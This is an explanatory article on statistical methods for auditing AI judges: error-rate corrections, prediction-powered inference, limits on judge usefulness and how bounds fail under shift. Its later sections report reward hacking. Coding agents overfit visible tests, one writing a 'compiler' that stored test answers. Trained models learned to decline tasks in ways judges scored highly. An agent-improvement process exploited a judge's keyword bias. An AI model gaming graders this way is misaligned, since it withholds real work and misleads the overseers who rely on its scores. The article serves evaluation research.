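Web search helps a lot, mainly by making the judge more accurate. On NQ-Open, its verdicts were right 54% of the time from memory and 79% with search results. But a 20% error rate is a generous limit. With α at 5%, the judge decided 12% of the TriviaQA cases and almost none on the other three benchmarks, even without the correction.

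The last column is there because the proof covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the main method searches for the best pair on the same cases used to certify it. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. They argue that the uncorrected method works in practice because the average error rate on the test questions stayed within α in every setting. That is fairly weak evidence, because the guarantee is that at least 95% of threshold choices will be within the limit. With an average of 18% across 100 random splits and a typical spread of one or two points, some splits could still be above 20%.

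The Bonferroni correction is too strict here. With 1,000 labelled cases there can be up to a million pairs of thresholds, and the correction treats each pair as a separate chance of error, although neighbouring pairs accept almost the same cases. At α = 20%, a pair that could pass with 14 clean cases without the correction needs 76 with it. Badshah and colleagues expect a better correction to give results much closer to the uncorrected ones.

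The auditor would probably do well to choose a pair of thresholds on 500 cases and test only that pair on the other 500. The smaller sample may not reduce the share decided by much. When the researchers used 500 cases instead of 1,000 with their uncorrected method, that share fell only from 74% to 70% on HotpotQA. The auditor should pick a pair that passes comfortably on the first half, because a pair right at the limit could easily fail on the second.

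### What the abstention guarantee leaves out

Both methods limit disagreement with whatever reference answers the auditor used. Jung and colleagues' chatbot collection has one person's preference for each comparison. Badshah and colleagues used a small language model to decide whether each answer matched the answer key. When they required identical wording instead, the share of NQ-Open cases that a larger judge could decide at α = 15% fell from 56% to zero, because the stricter labels counted many correct answers as wrong. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the checked ones.

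Even with perfect reference answers, α limits only the average error rate among the verdicts given. A judge that passes everything can stay within α if few answers are bad. An auditor who wants to limit missed bad answers can run the same threshold search on the false-pass rate, counting only the bad answers the judge decides. With α and δ at 10%, this requires at least 22 checked bad answers above the first threshold. If 8% of confident cases are bad, a random sample would need about 275 confident cases to include that many.

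## Correcting a score for the rater's errors

People often use an AI judge to score something, such as a model whose answers it marks. An auditor who has checked some of the verdicts can correct that score for the judge's mistakes. Several methods do this, and they can give very different margins of error from the same checked cases. When the judge is weak, some give a less precise estimate than using the checked cases alone.

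### How errors distort a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If a share θ of a model's answers are good, the judge's pass rate is

q = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

| Answers that are good | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% |

The pass rate is too high for models that give fewer than 75% good answers and too low for those that give more. At 75%, the false passes and false fails cancel out. The pass rate also understates progress, so when a model improves from 50% to 60% good answers, its pass rate rises by only six points.

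Lee and colleagues simulated this judge on test sets of 1,000 answers. The 95% intervals calculated from the raw pass rate almost never contained the true share of good answers, except at a few values of θ. More verdicts would only have narrowed the intervals around the wrong number.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Doctors have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978. Let s be the share of good answers that the judge passes and f its false-pass rate. Then q = sθ + f(1 − θ), and solving for θ gives

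θ = (q − f)/(s − f)

With a pass rate of 60%, the estimate is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 50%.

The auditor has to estimate all three inputs from samples. Raising q by one point raises the estimate by 1/(s − f) points. Raising s by one point lowers it by θ/(s − f), and raising f by one point lowers it by (1 − θ)/(s − f). Squaring these effects, multiplying each by the variance of its input and adding them up gives

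variance = [q(1 − q)/N + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

where N is the number of unchecked verdicts, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers among the checked cases.

Suppose experts check 200 answers and find that 100 are good and 100 are bad. The judge passed 90 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. Its pass rate over a very large number of answers is 60%, so the first term is practically zero and the variance is

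(0.25 × 0.09/100 + 0.25 × 0.21/100)/0.36 = 0.0021

The standard error is 4.6 percentage points, and the estimate is 50% ± 8.9 points. With 1,000 unchecked verdicts the margin would be 10.3 points, and with 10,000 it would be 9.1. Extra verdicts cannot bring the margin below 8.9 points, because they measure only how often the judge passes answers, and the remaining uncertainty is about how often the judge is wrong.

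The s − f in the denominator is the judge's pass rate on good answers minus its pass rate on bad ones. If the judge passes both equally often, this gap is zero and the score can't be corrected. If the judge passed 80% of bad answers instead of 30%, the gap would be ten points, any error in the inputs would be multiplied by up to ten, and the margin would be 49 points.

Even with the better judge, the correction does worse than ignoring the judge. If the 200 checked answers are a random sample, they alone give an estimate of 50% ± 6.9 points, because half of them are good. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the checked answers only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards this direct evidence about the model.

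Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats the checks alone, assuming unlimited verdicts and a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers. The judge must be right more than about 85% of the time even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are good. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps only if between 17% and 83% of the answers are good.

### Prediction-powered inference

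In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which doesn't require the judge's error rates. The auditor takes the judge's pass rate over all the answers and subtracts the average error in the checked cases. In the example, the judge passed 30 bad answers and failed 10 good ones among the 200 checked, so its pass rate there was (30 − 10)/200, or 10 points, too high. Subtracting 10 points from its 60% pass rate over all the answers gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

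If the checked cases are a random sample, their average error is an unbiased estimate of the average error in the whole batch, whatever causes the errors. With very many verdicts, the only uncertainty left is in that estimate. Each checked case counts as +1 if it is a false pass (15% of cases), −1 if it is a false fail (5%) and 0 otherwise, so the variance of a single case is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. Dividing by 200 checked cases and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.1 points and a margin of 6.0 points.

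This beats the 6.9 points from the checks alone, but a weaker judge could make it worse. The tuned version avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = share of good answers among checked cases + λ × (pass rate over all answers − pass rate among checked cases)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. If C is the covariance between verdicts and reference answers, the variance with n checks and very many verdicts is

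[θ(1 − θ) − 2λC + λ²q(1 − q)]/n

which is lowest at λ = C/(q(1 − q)). In the example, 45% of answers are both good and passed, so C = 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, and λ = 0.15/0.24 = 0.625. Substituting this value back gives

variance = θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²)/n

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and reference answers. Here ρ² = 0.375, so the margin is 5.5 points.

Among the checked cases, 90 of the 120 passes were good (75%), and so were 10 of the 80 fails (12.5%). The 0.625 is the difference between these shares, so each pass that replaces a fail in the batch adds 0.625 to the estimated number of good answers. For pass/fail verdicts, the tuned method is equivalent to estimating the share of good answers among passes and among fails, then weighting the two shares by group size, as in stratified sampling.

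The methods agree in this example only because the judge passed 60% of answers in both the sample and the whole batch. If it had passed 63% of the batch, they would have treated the extra three points differently:

| Method | Margin at a 60% pass rate | Estimate at 60% | Estimate at 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.9 points | 50% | 55% |
| 200 checks alone | ±6.9 points | 50% | 50% |
| Prediction-powered | ±6.0 points | 50% | 53% |
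| Tuned prediction-powered | ±5.5 points | 50% | 51.9% |

Rogan–Gladen divides the three points by 0.6, although much of the difference may be due to chance in which answers the experts happened to check. The weaker the judge, the more this overreaction costs. The next table keeps the 200 checks and the judge's 90% pass rate on good answers, and varies how many bad answers it passes:

| False-pass rate | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned |
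|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±5.2 | ±4.4 | ±4.2 |
| 30% | ±8.9 | ±6.0 | ±5.5 |
| 50% | ±14.3 | ±7.1 | ±6.2 |
| 70% | ±26.8 | ±7.7 | ±6.7 |
| 80% | ±49.0 | ±7.9 | ±6.9 |

As the judge gets worse, λ falls towards zero and the tuned method comes to rely on the checks alone. The guarantee that it never does worse than using only the checks holds only for large samples, because the estimate of λ is unreliable when there are few checks.

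### Efficiency or robustness

Researchers have disagreed about which correction to use. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the first table's ranking of the three corrections always holds when the checked cases are a random subset of the batch. In large samples, Rogan–Gladen has a higher variance than ordinary prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect, and the tuned version reaches the lowest possible variance for pass/fail verdicts. If the judge gives scores from 1 to 5, a single multiplier may not be enough, and they recommend estimating the average human score separately for each score the judge gives.

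They tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 trials, they revealed a random 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per pair of models) and calculated 90% intervals for Claude's win rate. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide on average, which is close to useless. The tuned intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate in about 90% of trials. In three of the six combinations of judge and models, the interval calculated from the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true win rate.

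These judges were too weak to help much, even with the best correction. The ordinary formula gives a 90% interval about 23 to 26 percentage points wide for 41 to 49 votes on their own.

Lee and colleagues (revised February 2026) accept that prediction-powered inference can have lower variance, but they prefer Rogan–Gladen because auditors often check one set of cases and then apply the results to another with a different share of good answers. Suppose the 200 checks come from last month's model, which got half its answers right, and the new model gets 80% right. The judge will pass 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 78% of the new model's answers.

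Rogan–Gladen gives the correct figure, (0.78 − 0.3)/0.6 = 80%. Ordinary prediction-powered inference subtracts last month's error of 10 points and gets 68%. The tuned version is even further off, at 50% + 0.625 × 18 points, or 61%, and its margin would still be about 5.5 points. This version assumes that 75% of passes and 12.5% of fails are good, as they were last month, but both shares rise when the model improves.

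Each side is right if its assumption holds. Chen and colleagues assume the checked cases are a random sample of the batch, and leave changes in the mix to future work. Lee and colleagues allow the mix to change, but assume the judge passes the same share of good answers, and the same share of bad ones, in both sets.

An auditor can make the first assumption true by drawing the checks at random. No similar step can guarantee the second, that the judge's error rates stay constant, because whatever changed the mix, such as a new model or harder questions, may also have changed those rates. In Chen and colleagues' data, when people preferred the other model to Claude, GPT-4o-mini agreed an estimated 74% of the time for one opponent and 44% for another. Each estimate comes from only about two dozen votes, so part of the difference is probably chance, but the results give no reason to assume constant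 error rates. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers.

An auditor who can check a random sample of the current batch should therefore use the tuned method. Rogan–Gladen is better when the only checked cases are old, or when someone has picked equal numbers of good and bad answers, so that their proportions can't be used to estimate those in the batch.

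An auditor who assembles the set deliberately can also choose the mix of good and bad answers. If only 10% of the new answers are good, most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's false passes. Checking 186 bad answers and 14 good ones would then give a margin of 10.2 points, instead of 13.5 with 100 of each. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten of each kind to find roughly the right split.

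### Certifying a model with a noisy judge

Sometimes the auditor only needs to know whether a model's share of bad answers is within a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert that limit into a limit on how many answers the judge may fail.

Suppose a company will accept at most 20% bad answers, and the judge is the one in the worked example, which fails 70% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. A model exactly at the limit would have 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22% of its answers failed. The auditor knows the judge's error rates only from 100 good and 100 bad checked cases, so the method subtracts a safety margin:

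1.645 × √(0.2² × 0.21/100 + 0.8² × 0.09/100) = 4.2 points

The model passes if the judge marks fewer than 17.8% of a very large number of its answers as bad. A model with 13% bad answers has an even chance of passing. If an auditor instead checked 200 of the model's own answers, the auditor could certify it if at most 30 were bad, so a model with 15% bad answers would have about an even chance. Checking the model's answers directly is better here, but the earlier checks can be reused for other models if the judge's error rates stay the same.

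A much better judge reverses the result. If it failed 95% of bad answers and 2% of good ones, a model with almost 18% bad answers would have an even chance of passing.

Feng and colleagues prove when their test beats direct checking, and confirm the pattern on collections of toxic comments and unsafe AI responses. Prediction-powered methods usually certified more of the deserving models than their test did. Feng and colleagues accept this disadvantage because their method shows which of the judge's error rates is causing the problem. An ideal test given the exact error rates did much better than every practical method. In the example, such a test could use the full 22% and, with enough verdicts, certify almost any model below the 20% limit. The 5% limit on wrong certifications holds only approximately, because it relies on normal approximations that can fail when very few cases are checked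 or failures are rare.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more out of the same data by restricting the judge's error rates to plausible values. Their method finds the values of θ, s and f that make all the checked and unchecked verdicts most likely, with s and f limited to 75% Bayesian intervals from the checked cases. In the worked example, s would have to lie between about 86% and 93%, and f between about 25% and 36%.

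This adds a small bias but reduces scatter. On toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the tuned prediction-powered estimate, which is like having 10% more checked cases. Applying the method separately to groups of cases with similar judge confidence lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

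Wrong limits cause an error that more data can't remove. If 2% of answers are bad and the auditor sets the judge's false-fail rate to a fixed value one percentage point too low, the estimated share of bad answers can exceed 3%. Shen and colleagues' theory covers fixed values like this but not intervals estimated from the same checked cases, so their method is better suited to a best estimate than to a guaranteed bound.

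### The factor-two limit

With very many verdicts, the tuned method gives n checks the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) checks without a judge. In the worked example, 200 checks give the same precision as 320. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can do better with pass/fail verdicts and randomly chosen checks. It also shows that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, so such a judge can at most double the effective number of checks, however many verdicts it gives.

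To see why, suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it catches all 100 bad answers and its mistakes are all good answers that it fails. Even then, only half of the 200 answers it fails are bad, so an auditor who sees a fail has no better than even odds of guessing whether the answer is bad.

In general, let e be the share of answers that are bad and also the share of verdicts that are wrong. In this best case the judge fails a share 2e of the answers, and the covariance between verdicts and truth is e − e × 2e = e(1 − 2e). Dividing its square by the two variances gives

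ρ² = e²(1 − 2e)² / [e(1 − e) × 2e(1 − 2e)] = (1 − 2e)/(2(1 − e))

ρ² is always below one half and approaches one half as e approaches zero. With e at 10%, ρ² is 0.44, and 200 checks give about the same precision as 360 checks would without the judge. If the judge makes more mistakes than the model, or passes some of the bad answers, ρ² is lower.

The theorem matters most for new models that are better than any available judge. It doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, Dorner and colleagues' bound rises from two to four. The bound covers only unbiased methods, so a method like Shen and colleagues', which accepts some bias, could in principle exceed it.

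Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible gain for real models from 2024. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gain was often far below two and exceeded two only when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it never reached two. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts, the gains were larger, but they stayed below two when it judged models of similar or greater strength.

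A limited number of verdicts reduces the gain further. With n checks among N verdicts, the effective number of checks is n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)). At ρ² = 0.4, 30 checks among 300 verdicts give an effective number of about 47. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2, where the gain in simulations could be as small as 6%.

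### An audit of 56 pairs of models

In October 2026 Choi and colleagues published a test of how often a judge reduces the number of human labels needed. They had eight models answer up to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and then had each model judge the answers of the other seven. This gave 413,562 verdicts across 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Another 56 pairs gave 55,971 verdicts on 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, which include images. The answer keys showed which verdicts were right.

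For each pair, they calculated how many human labels the Rogan–Gladen correction would need to match the precision of direct random checks. Using the judge saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. The best result came from GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, where each human label replaced 1.45 direct checks.

Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers were right 84% of the time, but each verdict gave only a quarter as much information as a direct check. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been right almost as often.

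Even the six successes depend on how much a human label costs. Reaching a given precision with a judge requires many paid verdicts, and Choi and colleagues used API prices to calculate the human label cost above which using the judge is worthwhile. This threshold was about $0.09 for GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, and about $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55 for the other five pairs.

These estimates favor the judge because they assume that the auditor can divide the labels between good and bad answers in the best proportion, and they ignore the effort of finding enough answers of each kind. The number of pairs that save labels also assumes that the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited.

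The test is too harsh in another respect, because it uses Rogan–Gladen, the least efficient correction when the checks are random. With the pass rates given earlier for GPT-5.5 on MMMU-Pro (84% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones), the formulas above imply that 200 labels are worth about 50 direct checks under Rogan–Gladen and about 250 under tuned prediction-powered inference. The finding that judges rarely save labels therefore applies only to Rogan–Gladen. With the tuned method, most of the pairs would probably have saved some labels, though seldom many.

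Choi and colleagues also tested direct checking, with answers grouped by the confidence that the answering model reported. The models' confidence was often badly inflated, and on MMMU-Pro all eight were overconfident, by as much as 59.6 points. Grouping still helped. With 200 checks of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, divided in proportion to group size, the typical error in its estimated accuracy was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for simple random sampling. This improvement is equivalent to about a quarter more checks and requires no judge. Giving every group the same number of checks raised the typical error to 4.56 points.

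### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often check that a judge agrees with people on a small sample and then analyse its raw scores as if people had given them. High agreement limits how wrong a score can be. If a judge agrees with the reference answers on 95% of cases, its pass rate is within five points of the true rate.

But the error can go in either direction, and it can differ between the models being compared. Two models that each give good answers 80% of the time could score 85% and 75% from a judge that agrees with people on 95% of each model's answers. Dorner and colleagues calculate that agreement would have to be above 99% for each model to guarantee the right order for models two points apart.

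When the judge's own answers serve as the answer key, a better model can score lower than a worse one, because a model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 84 right and six more, while model B gets those 84 right and ten more. Model A also shares ten of the judge's wrong answers, so it matches the judge on 94 questions. Model B shares only six, so it matches on 90 and gets the lower score.

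A judge can also agree with people often and still provide no information about which answers are good. If people rate 90% of answers as good and the judge passes a random 90% of them, it will agree with people 82% of the time. Its pass rate will be exactly right, but its verdicts will be unrelated to quality, so they can't make the estimate from the human checks more precise.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, published in September 2026, measures how ordinary significance tests perform on raw judge scores. In simulations where the groups didn't differ, a valid test should report a difference 5% of the time, but tests on raw pass/fail verdicts with a kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) did so about 37% of the time. The paper also introduces evalstats, a free software package that applies prediction-powered corrections to such tests.

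For ratings from 1 to 5, false findings were most common at agreement levels between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers call "almost perfect". This is probably because agreement rises as a judge's random scatter falls, and less scatter makes a slight lean towards one group more likely to look statistically significant. The rate of false findings fell back to 5% only above 0.99. With the corrected tests, it stayed close to 5% throughout.

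The same thing happened with real essays. Six AI judges rated 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and the study averaged their ratings. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, the averages agreed with trained human raters at a kappa of 0.66, which is conventionally called "substantial" agreement. A test on the raw AI ratings found a significant difference between the topics (p = 0.0002), but the human ratings of all 860 essays showed none (p = 0.47). The AI judges had rated one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 too low, and with hundreds of essays that was enough to produce a false finding.

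With the correction, the p-value was 0.31. The study repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of human-rated essays, and the corrected tests led to a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as tests using the human ratings alone. The raw analysis gave the same false result every time because it didn't use the human ratings.

evalstats refuses to correct for a judge with fewer than 15 human labels per group, partly because false findings are hardest to control in samples that small. The cutoff is a rough one, and 15 labels can still give a misleading result if the judge happens to agree with all of them. Prediction-powered inference then estimates the judge's average error as zero, with no uncertainty, although a judge that is right in 15 random checks could still be wrong on up to 18% of cases. evalstats doesn't yet guard against this. For pass/fail verdicts, the paper suggests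 adding two imaginary cases to each group's labels, one false pass and one false fail, and disclosing that they were added.

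## When a bound stops applying

A confidence bound covers the cases the auditor sampled, judged by the rater as it was then. If the share of good cases later changes, the auditor can sometimes adjust for it with arithmetic, but a change in the kind of cases or in the rater usually requires new checks.

### A change in the share of good cases

Suppose a judge passes 2% of bad answers and fails 5% of good ones. How far anyone can trust its passes depends on how many of the answers are good. For 10,000 answers:

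| Answers that are good | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Share of passes that are wrong | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,550 | 20 | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 68% | 2.0% |

When half the answers are good, about 2% of the judge's passes are wrong. That share rises to about 68% when only 1% of the answers are good, even though the judge is just as good at telling good answers from bad ones. The overall error rate falls, so an auditor who tracked only that rate would think the judging had improved.

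The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds that a pass is wrong = (bad answers / good answers) × (false-pass rate / (1 − false-fail rate))

If 1% of answers are good, the ratio of wrong passes to correct ones is 99 × 0.02/0.95, or about 2 to 1. For only 5% of passes to be wrong, the judge's false-pass rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.05%.

Searches for something rare run into this problem. *NOVA* (2026) is a theoretical study of AI systems that generate possible discoveries and keep those that pass verification. It shows that as new valid results become scarce, invalid ones can come to dominate what the system accepts, even if the false-pass rate is small. Verification then has to become more thorough as the search goes on.

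The share of passes that are wrong also becomes more uncertain as good answers become rarer. If the judge passed 2 of 100 checked bad answers, the 95% upper bound on its false-pass rate is 6.2%. When half the answers are good, that bound limits wrong passes to about 6% of all passes. When only 1% are good, the limit is 87%.

The auditor can keep using the old false-pass and false-fail rates here but, as with the Rogan–Gladen correction, whatever changed the share of good answers may have changed those rates too.

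### A change in the cases themselves

A judge's accuracy in one subject can be a poor guide to its accuracy in another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested two judges on two small models' answers to maths and biology questions. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each judge's pass rates on right and wrong answers.

| Judge | Maths, Gemma 3's answers | Maths, Qwen 2.5's answers | Biology, Gemma 3's answers | Biology, Qwen 2.5's answers |
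|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 40 | 52 | 9 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64 | 67 | 18 | 53 |

Both judges did worse in biology, and far worse on Gemma 3's answers. An auditor who reused one set of checked cases for both Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 would have ranked them in the wrong order. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate in biology, but the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared checks put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other.

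A new model can make the cases harder to judge even if the questions stay the same. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) checked the original tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, against a more thorough set. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is probably because a weak model's wrong programs fail in obvious ways, while a stronger model's fail only on unusual inputs. A rater's false-pass rate measured on last year's model may therefore be much too low an estimate for this year's.

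If a rater gives scores, resetting the passing threshold for each model can partly fix this, but a pass/fail test has no threshold to reset. With 16 of 19 automated scorers, wrong maths answers from a larger Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. The pattern disappeared once Iyengar reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed.

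Judges' error rates can also vary with question difficulty within a single benchmark. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' average error rates suggested that taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one should have raised success by 10 points when choosing among 64 answers. The actual gain was 4.8 points because of this variation.

Superficial changes can also reverse a verdict. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested judges on pairs of answers where people had chosen the better one, then introduced twelve kinds of irrelevant change. For example, they made the worse answer longer, added citations to it, or told the judge that most people preferred it. Depending on the judge, between 10% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 42% (Prometheus-7B) of the verdicts that had been right became wrong.

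Accuracy on the unaltered pairs didn't reveal this weakness. Two of the automated judges were right on 83% of the original pairs, but one lost 11% of its correct verdicts on the altered pairs and the other lost 23%. These percentages overstate the net loss of accuracy for some judges, because verdicts also flipped from wrong to right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, so its accuracy fell by only about two points, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell by more than 21. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

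A drop in accuracy from one domain to another may be a poor sign that an auditor's old corrections have stopped working. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this with 13 judges and eight domains, fitting a correction to each judge's scores in one domain and applying it in another. Over 1,176 such transfers, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the failure of the correction was 0.25, with an interval that included zero. With answers from a second model, the correlation was 0.09.

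### Cases that are easy to check

Auditors tend to check raters on cases whose answers are easy to get, such as exam questions with an answer key, past patients whose outcome is known, or programs that come with tests. But hospitals and companies have less need of a rater for cases they can settle this easily. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) connects this to the wider problem in AI safety that people can reliably supervise only the easier tasks.

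The difference can be large in software. The automated grader for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, accepts any solution that passes the project's tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

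The maintainers were not perfect references either. They accepted only 68% of 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. After METR adjusted for this, the maintainers' scores for the AI models were still about 24 percentage points below the grader's. Part of that gap exists because the tests check whether the code behaves as specified in certain situations, whereas a maintainer has to decide whether to take responsibility for it.

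An auditor can get some idea of how often the judge errs on harder cases by recording how long each check took. If the judge errs on 1% of the cases that experts settle in five minutes and 8% of those that take an hour, it would be unsafe to assume a 1% error rate on the cases they give up on. For those, 8% is a better starting point, though not an upper bound.

### Trying again until the rater passes something

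Many AI systems use a rater to select answers. A model makes attempts until the rater passes one. Suppose the rater has a 2% false-pass rate and a 5% false-fail rate, and the model gets 1,000 questions. For half of the questions, 50% of the model's attempts are good, and for the other half, 1% are.

| Attempts allowed per question | Questions with a passed answer | Passed answers that are wrong |
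|---|---|---|
| 1 | 257 | 15 (6%) |
| 10 | 628 | 97 (15%) |
| 100 | 974 | 331 (34%) |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row. The judge passes an answer to each easy question within a few attempts, so nearly all the later attempts are on hard questions, where a passed answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

Iyengar gives the general formula. Let p be the share of attempts that are good, τ the share of good answers the judge passes, f its false-pass rate, and s = τp + f(1 − p) its overall pass rate. The chance of ending up with a right answer after at most N attempts is

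(τp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of passes that are correct, which is 98% on the easy questions here and 32% on the hard ones. More attempts cannot improve it. The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as the number of attempts, N, grows.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, saw a similar pattern in maths solutions. Human experts re-marked solutions that an automatic verifier had passed. They judged 28% wrong on problems where the model needed two attempts to get a pass, 35% where it needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight. Two AI judges marked the same solutions and found fewer than 25% wrong even in the last group.

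### Keeping the best-scored candidate

Generating many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score can be even riskier, because this favors whatever the judge overrates most. Suppose a judge scores answers correctly except for 1 in 1,000, which are bad but have some feature that makes the judge score them above every good answer. A random audit of 200 verdicts will find no errors 82% of the time, and the resulting upper bound of 1.5% on the error rate will be correct. But if a company generates 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep a bad answer 63% of the time.

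Even random mistakes make a verifier much less useful. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model wrote 32 answers to each school maths problem, and a verifier chose among them. A single answer was right 21% of the time. Selection raised this to 77% with a perfect verifier, 53% with 10% of its verdicts flipped at random, and 29% with 30% flipped.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. A majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, accepted 53% of the wrong answers, compared with 51% for a single verdict. On GPQA, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single verdict did.

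Coding agents, which write and revise software with little human help, can look for weaknesses in a rater as they work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined those features as a real user would. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rates were 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored the answers to the visible tests.

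The gap was larger for larger programs. It never exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 points on some over 25,000. Longer searches didn't reliably close it. Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, in which an agent pursues the score instead of the real goal. Some of the gap may be bad engineering, since an honest programmer can also write parts that work separately but fail together. Either cause would mislead someone relying on the visible tests.

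### Training on the rater's scores

Developers also train models to get high scores from a judge, which applies the same pressure over many thousands of answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the scores of small judges and evaluated them with a larger judge as the gold standard. On a fixed set of answers, the small judges' scores had closely matched the larger judge's. By the end of training, most of the models got nearly the maximum score from the judge used to train them but low scores from the gold-standard judge.

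Judges that reasoned before scoring only appeared to solve this. The gold-standard scores rose as well, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that in the most successful case the model had learned to decline the task in a way that both judges scored highly. It also did well on a public benchmark with a third judge. Neither a high agreement rate before training nor a second AI judge afterwards would have exposed the problem.

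A system can find a judge's weaknesses without being told about them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated process for improving AI agents that found a judge's bias toward certain keywords on its own, because using those words was easier than doing the task precisely.

To get a valid bound in all these cases, an auditor should draw the random sample from the answers that survive selection, or from the trained model's answers. If the developer then resumes training with the same judge, that bound will stop applying too.

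### A change in the rater

AI companies often replace their models, and a new version of a judge may behave differently from the old one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma was stricter on a special set of test proposals, but the difference on ordinary ones was small enough to be due to chance.

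The new Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Someone using it to select the top 30% would have replaced 59% of the selection, mostly because of how ties were broken. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so a user who read a few might not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and on code reviews the same version's scores still separated good work from bad.

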